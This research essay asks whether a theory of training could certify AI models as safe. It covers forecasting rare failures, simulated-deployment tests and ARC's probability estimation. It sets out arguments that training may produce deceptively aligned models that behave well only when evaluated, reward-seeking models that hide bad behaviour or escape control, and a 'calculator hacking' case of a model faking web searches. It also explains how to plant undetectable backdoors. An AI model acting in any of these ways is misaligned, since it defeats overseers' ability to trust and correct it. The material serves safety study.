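OpenAI does not give customers the intermediate checkpoints of models they fine-tune, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried a smaller step size on GPT-4o. With the step size at 3% of the default, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and the alignment gap shrank by 76.5%. They tried only one reduced step size, so a better setting may exist. A theory that could calculate the best step size in advance would be much more useful than trial and error.

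### Forecasts that carry over to stronger models

Some forecasts hold for more capable models. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest. Its average AUROC was about 0.80, both in this test and when they divided the models at random. Forecasting for stronger models was therefore apparently no harder than forecasting for other models the forecaster hadn't been fitted to.

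This is evidence against the view that every new generation of models makes earlier results useless. It is limited, though, because one of the five strongest models has only nine billion weights, so the test concerns capability more than size. The forecaster also relies mainly on the dataset, which is the same for every model.

The result from Chen and colleagues is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's. A forecaster could correctly rank three datasets from most to least dangerous in both small and large models, even if the failure rates rose from 0.1%, 0.02% and 0.01% in the small models to 10%, 2% and 1% in the large ones. That ranking would help a developer decide what to test first, but a certificate that failure rates stay at or below 0.1% would be badly wrong for all three datasets in the large models.

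### Testing the two extrapolations

To test predictions across training stages, researchers could combine three pretrained models, three fine-tuning datasets and three reinforcement learning graders into 27 recipes. They would run each recipe ten times and measure how often the final models showed a particular failure. Forecasters would see the results for one starting recipe and the six that differ from it in a single stage, then predict the results for the remaining 20.

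The formula for reinforcement learning implies that a grader adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a failure, whatever those odds were before. A simple first guess is that each choice of pretrained model or dataset also adds a fixed amount, in which case forecasters could add up the effects of the three stages. If those forecasts were accurate, theorists could study each stage separately. If forecasts were accurate only when they used tests of the partly trained models, developers would have to check the model after every stage. If those forecasts failed too, the final model would be the only reliable source of evidence.

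To test predictions for larger models, researchers could train models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion weights, using the same recipe apart from planned changes in the amount of data and the step size. Theorists would then predict how often a model with 300 billion weights would show each of 20 failures, including some that become more common with size and some that do not. Each prediction would have a 95% range. About 19 of the results should fall within their ranges, which would have to be narrow enough to show whether the model met the limit for each failure. The theory's predictions should also be more accurate than assuming that the largest model would fail as often as the one with 30 billion weights.

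## Can a theory rule out rare or concealed failures?

Passing both tests would show that a theory can predict failures common enough to measure. But some of the failures that worry developers most are too rare to appear in a test, and a model might conceal others.

### One query in ten million

A model that gives a catastrophic answer to one query in ten million will give about 100 such answers over a billion queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate measured in tests to estimate expected incidents. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. A developer who tried a million queries on the model above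 would have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophic answers.

A failure triggered by one query in ten million would hardly change average loss, which theories of training predict best. If each catastrophic answer added 10 to the loss on its query, the average would rise by 0.000001, and no scaling law is accurate to that many digits. Training might not correct the failure either. If a model were trained on ten million examples drawn from the same distribution as the queries, there would be a 37% chance that none of them contained the trigger.

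Counting training runs is no better. Even if all 278 of Yang and Park's pretraining runs had produced sound models, the true share of bad runs could still be about 1.1%, because

(1 − p)^278 = 0.05 when p ≈ 0.011.

If checks find no bad models in 278 training runs, the most that can be concluded with 95% confidence is that the failure rate is below about 1.1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. Both figures assume that the checks catch every bad model. If they catch only half, the bound for 278 runs doubles to about 2.2%. If they catch none, a clean record provides no information about the failure rate.

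For a task with several steps, how much a clean test record rules out depends on whether the agent would keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone ten times, and it fails every time. If each failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent would keep its progress, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts.

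Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened so far, and the test does not check this. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of two milestones, but a single hidden condition decides both. It then completes the task 1% of the time, not 0.01%. A model that waits for the right opportunity would have this kind of hidden condition.

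An equation could in principle give a probability of one in a billion as easily as one in ten, which is an advantage of theory over counting observed failures. No theory of training yet gives such probabilities for a safety failure. Researchers have instead found ways to estimate the probability of rare failures from the trained model.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. A query that usually draws a refusal might draw a harmful answer one time in a million, and they call this chance its *elicitation probability*. They then study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

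Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that when n is large,

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave, and the researchers fit the constants to the ten highest-scoring test queries. Suppose, for illustration, that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The formula gives the rest.

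| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The developer would almost certainly see no failures among the 1,000 answers, but could still forecast that a much larger deployment would include queries that often cause failures.

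To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then estimated how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 0.05 on average.

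Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for certifying a model. If the forecast is one failure in 5,000, the true rate could be one in 500. The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six. The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt theirs. If a model fails only when given a particular password, ordinary queries may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, with no trend to extrapolate.

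### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make test queries realistic by taking them from users' conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release.

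The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They first tested whether the method could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time on the categories also covered by OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Across all categories, the method was correct 84% of the time.

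Overall, the method did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it did better on 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other 9. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

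Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Sampling riskier conversations more often, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, might help if the old conversations contain anything similar to what triggers the failure. They may not if the new model can use tools that its predecessor lacked.

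The more promising result for concealed failures is that the simulation did not look much like a test. When the researchers asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 99–100% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On three measures of evaluation awareness, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. This similarity would make it harder for a model to behave well only when evaluated, though it could still withhold bad behaviour until it had an opportunity that no replayed conversation offers.

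### Estimating a probability from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to estimate the probability of failures far too rare to find by sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a particular rare word would be the most likely next word in small transformers with one, two or four layers. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running about four billion random inputs.

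*Importance sampling* worked best. It searches for inputs that cause the rare output, tries those inputs more often than they naturally occur, and corrects for doing so:

p = average of f(x)·P(x)/Q(x),

where f(x) is 1 if input x causes the output and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the input's natural probability and Q(x) is the probability with which researchers sample it. If a trigger naturally occurs once in 100 million inputs and researchers include it in one sample out of ten, each hit counts as one ten-millionth. The average is then one in 100 million, which is correct. But if the search never finds the trigger, the estimate is zero.

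That happened often for the rarest outputs when *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. One alternative recombines parts of the activations from different inputs, which turns n examples into n² combinations. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats the parts as independent. The paper proposed a third method, which multiplies a series of less extreme probabilities. A chance of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight chances of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. The methods' ranking depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A developer who wants a certificate should penalise them heavily, which favours the method that overestimates.

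Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling: they alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and reweight them to estimate how often the original would produce them. This makes harmful answers easier to find, but the estimate applies only to the queries the researchers chose.

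ARC's more ambitious aim is to calculate the probability from the weights without running the model. The method in its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* starts with a description of how the inputs vary and works out, layer by layer, how the activations vary. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times too low for sampling to detect.

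These networks were untrained, with random weights. The guarantee in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) holds on average over random weights as width grows without limit. Training creates specific relationships between neurons that the method does not track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder to handle. If its methods can handle trained networks, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and keep training until the estimate is acceptably low. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

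All of these methods need the trained model, so they are alternatives to a theory of training rather than support for it. Replaying conversations is also an alternative to inspection, because it uses only the model's replies and, for some categories, its written reasoning. ARC's method is a form of inspection that gives a number without anyone having to understand the mechanism. It would still have to be accurate for inputs unlike those the researchers specified.

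### Two routes to a deceptive model

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. An *internally aligned* model has the developer's goal built in. A *corrigibly aligned* model pursues whatever goal it finds in some source, such as its instructions. A *deceptively aligned* model wants something else, but behaves well because it expects that training would otherwise change it.

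The training data fit all three, as they did both the colour rule and the shape rule, so a forecast has to rely on inductive bias. Hubinger assumes that the developer's goal is complex and that training is varied enough to make the model fully understand it. The talk then considers high and low path dependence separately.

If training is highly path dependent, the order in which a model learns things matters. Early in training, the model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, because the coin was always on that side. Meanwhile, the model learns about the world, including how its own training works. Both kinds of learning have diminishing returns, so Hubinger expects them to advance together, and expects the model to understand what training rewards before its own goals match it.

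Gradient descent can close that gap by making the model aim at its understanding of the developer's goal. Hubinger thinks this takes many corrections, because the model can aim at slightly the wrong thing, like a duckling that follows the first creature it sees instead of its mother. Alternatively, training can turn the existing goals into long-term ones. A model that wants to collect coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now so that it can collect coins later. Hubinger considers this a much smaller change, and it would improve performance immediately.

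If path dependence is low, training reaches the simplest solution regardless of the path it takes. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need the same knowledge and planning ability, so Hubinger compares the complexity of their goals. An internally aligned model must contain the developer's whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned model must contain an exact description of where to find that goal. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest, so its advantage in simplicity grows with the complexity of the developer's goal.

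Deception takes extra computation, since the model has to work out why it should behave. A preference for fast solutions would therefore favour honest models, but Hubinger doubts that developers could impose a strong one without hurting performance. In a translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger concludes that deception is the default on both routes, but does not know how strongly training favors deceptive models over honest ones. He expresses the gap in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If honest models were ten bits behind, the odds of deception would be about 1,000 to 1. Reducing the risk to one in a thousand would then mean shifting the odds about 20 bits toward honesty, ten to make them even and ten more to bring the risk down to that level. If honest models were 10,000 bits behind, developers would have to rethink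 training entirely.

### Why the critics forecast the opposite

The claim that there are more ways to be deceptive than honest is a *counting argument*. *Counting arguments in ai safety* defines this as an argument that X is more likely than Y because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, unless there is a strong reason to expect Y.

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Far more possible functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks often succeed. The number of possibilities therefore reveals little until we know how strongly training favours each one. In symbols,

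odds of deception = N·w_d / w_a,

where N is the number of possible deceptive goals, w_d is the average weight that training gives each of them, and w_a is the weight it gives the honest solution. With a million deceptive goals and equal weights, the odds are a million to one in favour of deception. If training favours the honest solution a billionfold, they are a thousand to one against.

This refutes a simple counting argument, but not Hubinger's argument from simplicity, which gives simpler goals more weight. That argument holds only if gradient descent tends to produce goals with short descriptions, and whether it does is still an open question. Hubinger's argument about the order of learning does not depend on counting.

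Another critic accepts much of Hubinger's picture of training but puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. The critic argues that to become deceptively aligned, a model must have goals about the world, care about the distant future, understand the developer's goal and know that it is in training. The critic also argues that pretraining on human text teaches a model concepts such as following instructions and acting ethically before it has strong goals of its own, so fine-tuning only has to direct the model towards those concepts.

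The critic also argues that no series of small improvements leads to deception. Suppose training has 1,000 episodes left, and an update makes a model care about the next two episodes instead of one. The model still gains nothing by waiting for training to end, and the competing goal may hurt its performance now. Because gradient descent works through small changes, it should push against caring about later episodes.

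Both sides assume that models learn about the world early. Hubinger infers that a model's knowledge will develop faster than its goals, which leaves room for deception. The critic infers that the model will already have the right concept when its goals form, so training can use it. They disagree about how hard it is to make a concept the model already has into its goal, and about whether caring slightly more about the future improves performance. Experiments and theory could address both of these questions about gradient descent, but neither side has measured the answers.

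Until someone does, neither forecast deserves much confidence. A theory would need to be very precise to settle the matter. With a million training examples, an error of 1 in estimating λ, the complexity term from singular learning theory, could shift the odds by a factor of a million. So a theory could predict loss extremely well and still be wrong about the model's motives. Even the optimistic forecast would not be enough for a certificate with a limit of 0.1%, since a figure just below 1% is almost ten times that limit.

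The optimistic estimate also excludes models that directly pursue reward, which Christiano considers a serious possibility. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that penalising bad behaviour may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid being caught, and that recent evidence has made this look more likely. Such a model might escape human control just to cheat without being penalised, even if it had no long-term goal.

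Christiano thinks current systems focus on their immediate tasks, which partly supports the critic. But if a capable model drifted into an ambitious long-term goal, it would have a reason to look good in every evaluation, and training would reinforce the change. Developers who reward behaviour alone cannot penalise either motive. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

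If path dependence is high, Hubinger suggests inspecting a model's early goals, before it has any reason to hide them. If path dependence is low, early goals may reveal little about the final ones, and a theory of simplicity would be more valuable. Such a theory would also carry more risk, because most runs of a recipe might turn out the same way.

### If the theory is wrong

A developer who relies on a theory needs to allow for mistakes in it. Let δ be the risk according to the theory, w the chance that the theory is wrong about this recipe, and f the chance of a bad model if it is. The total risk is

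(1 − w)·δ + w·f,

which is at least w·f, even if the theory puts the risk at zero. With the earlier figures of 1% for w and 5% for f, that minimum is 1 in 2,000.

The value of f depends on the kind of failure. If the theory is wrong about which motives training favours, and path dependence is low, nearly every run might produce a deceptive model.

| Chance that the theory is wrong | Chance of a bad model if it is | Lowest possible total risk |
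|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

To meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 when f is 5%, the developer would have to be 99.98% sure of the theory. If the theory made no mistakes on 300 independent recipes, its error rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. Getting that bound down to 0.02% would take about 15,000 recipes without a mistake. The developer would also count any concealed failure as a success. Mathematical proof can remove errors of reasoning, but the theorem may still assume something untrue of the real network, such as infinite width.

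Even an imperfect inspection of the model helps here. With the inspection method from the earlier illustration, a pass would lower a risk of 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 9,000. That calculation assumes the inspection still works when the theory fails. If the theory and the inspection tools were based on the same mistaken idea of how networks represent concepts, the inspection could miss the problem too.

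### Flaws that inspection cannot find

Inspection also has a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no feasible method could detect. A *backdoor* lets someone who knows a secret change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

Their first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer when part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester without the key could not feasibly find such an input, however many queries they tried, so behavioural testing would not reveal the change. Someone who examined the model might still notice the part that checks signatures.

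Another construction survives full access to the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that computes many random features of its input and learns only how to combine them. In one version, each feature has the form

cos(2π(w·x + b)),

where x is the input and w and b are random. The attacker chooses a secret s and draws each w so that w·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and can reverse the model's answer. Without s, the altered features look like ordinary random ones.

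Both proofs depend on certain problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The signature construction requires only that some secure signature scheme exists. The cosine version relies on the difficulty of continuous learning with errors, which researchers have tied to the difficulty of problems on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a faint sparse pattern in noisy data.

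None of the cryptographic results published in 2026 overturns these proofs, although some come close to their assumptions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, expects the attack to improve. The lattice-based proof relies on general lattices, so the algorithm does not directly apply to it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use, without naming the algorithms. They said the newer US post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes, were unaffected, so the signature construction still has schemes to use. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gave a faster algorithm for a famous logic problem, but the algorithm is not fast enough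 to rule out secure signatures. A proof that P equals NP would rule them out, but whether P equals NP is still unknown.

The result covers only flaws that an attacker designs to be undetectable, so it doesn't show that inspection can never work. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce cryptography. The proof for inspectors with full access to the weights is also limited to models much simpler than today's language models. *Oblivious defense in ML models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some settings a defender can even remove a backdoor without finding it.

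The attack on random features is also a problem for theory, because the attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random choices. A theory might correctly show that only one seed in a billion gives a bad model, but this would offer no protection if the attacker chose that seed. The developer would also need to prove that the seed was random, for example by using random numbers that a public source released after the recipe was fixed. With that safeguard, a reliable theory could bound the risk from a kind of flaw that no feasible inspection of the finished model could find.
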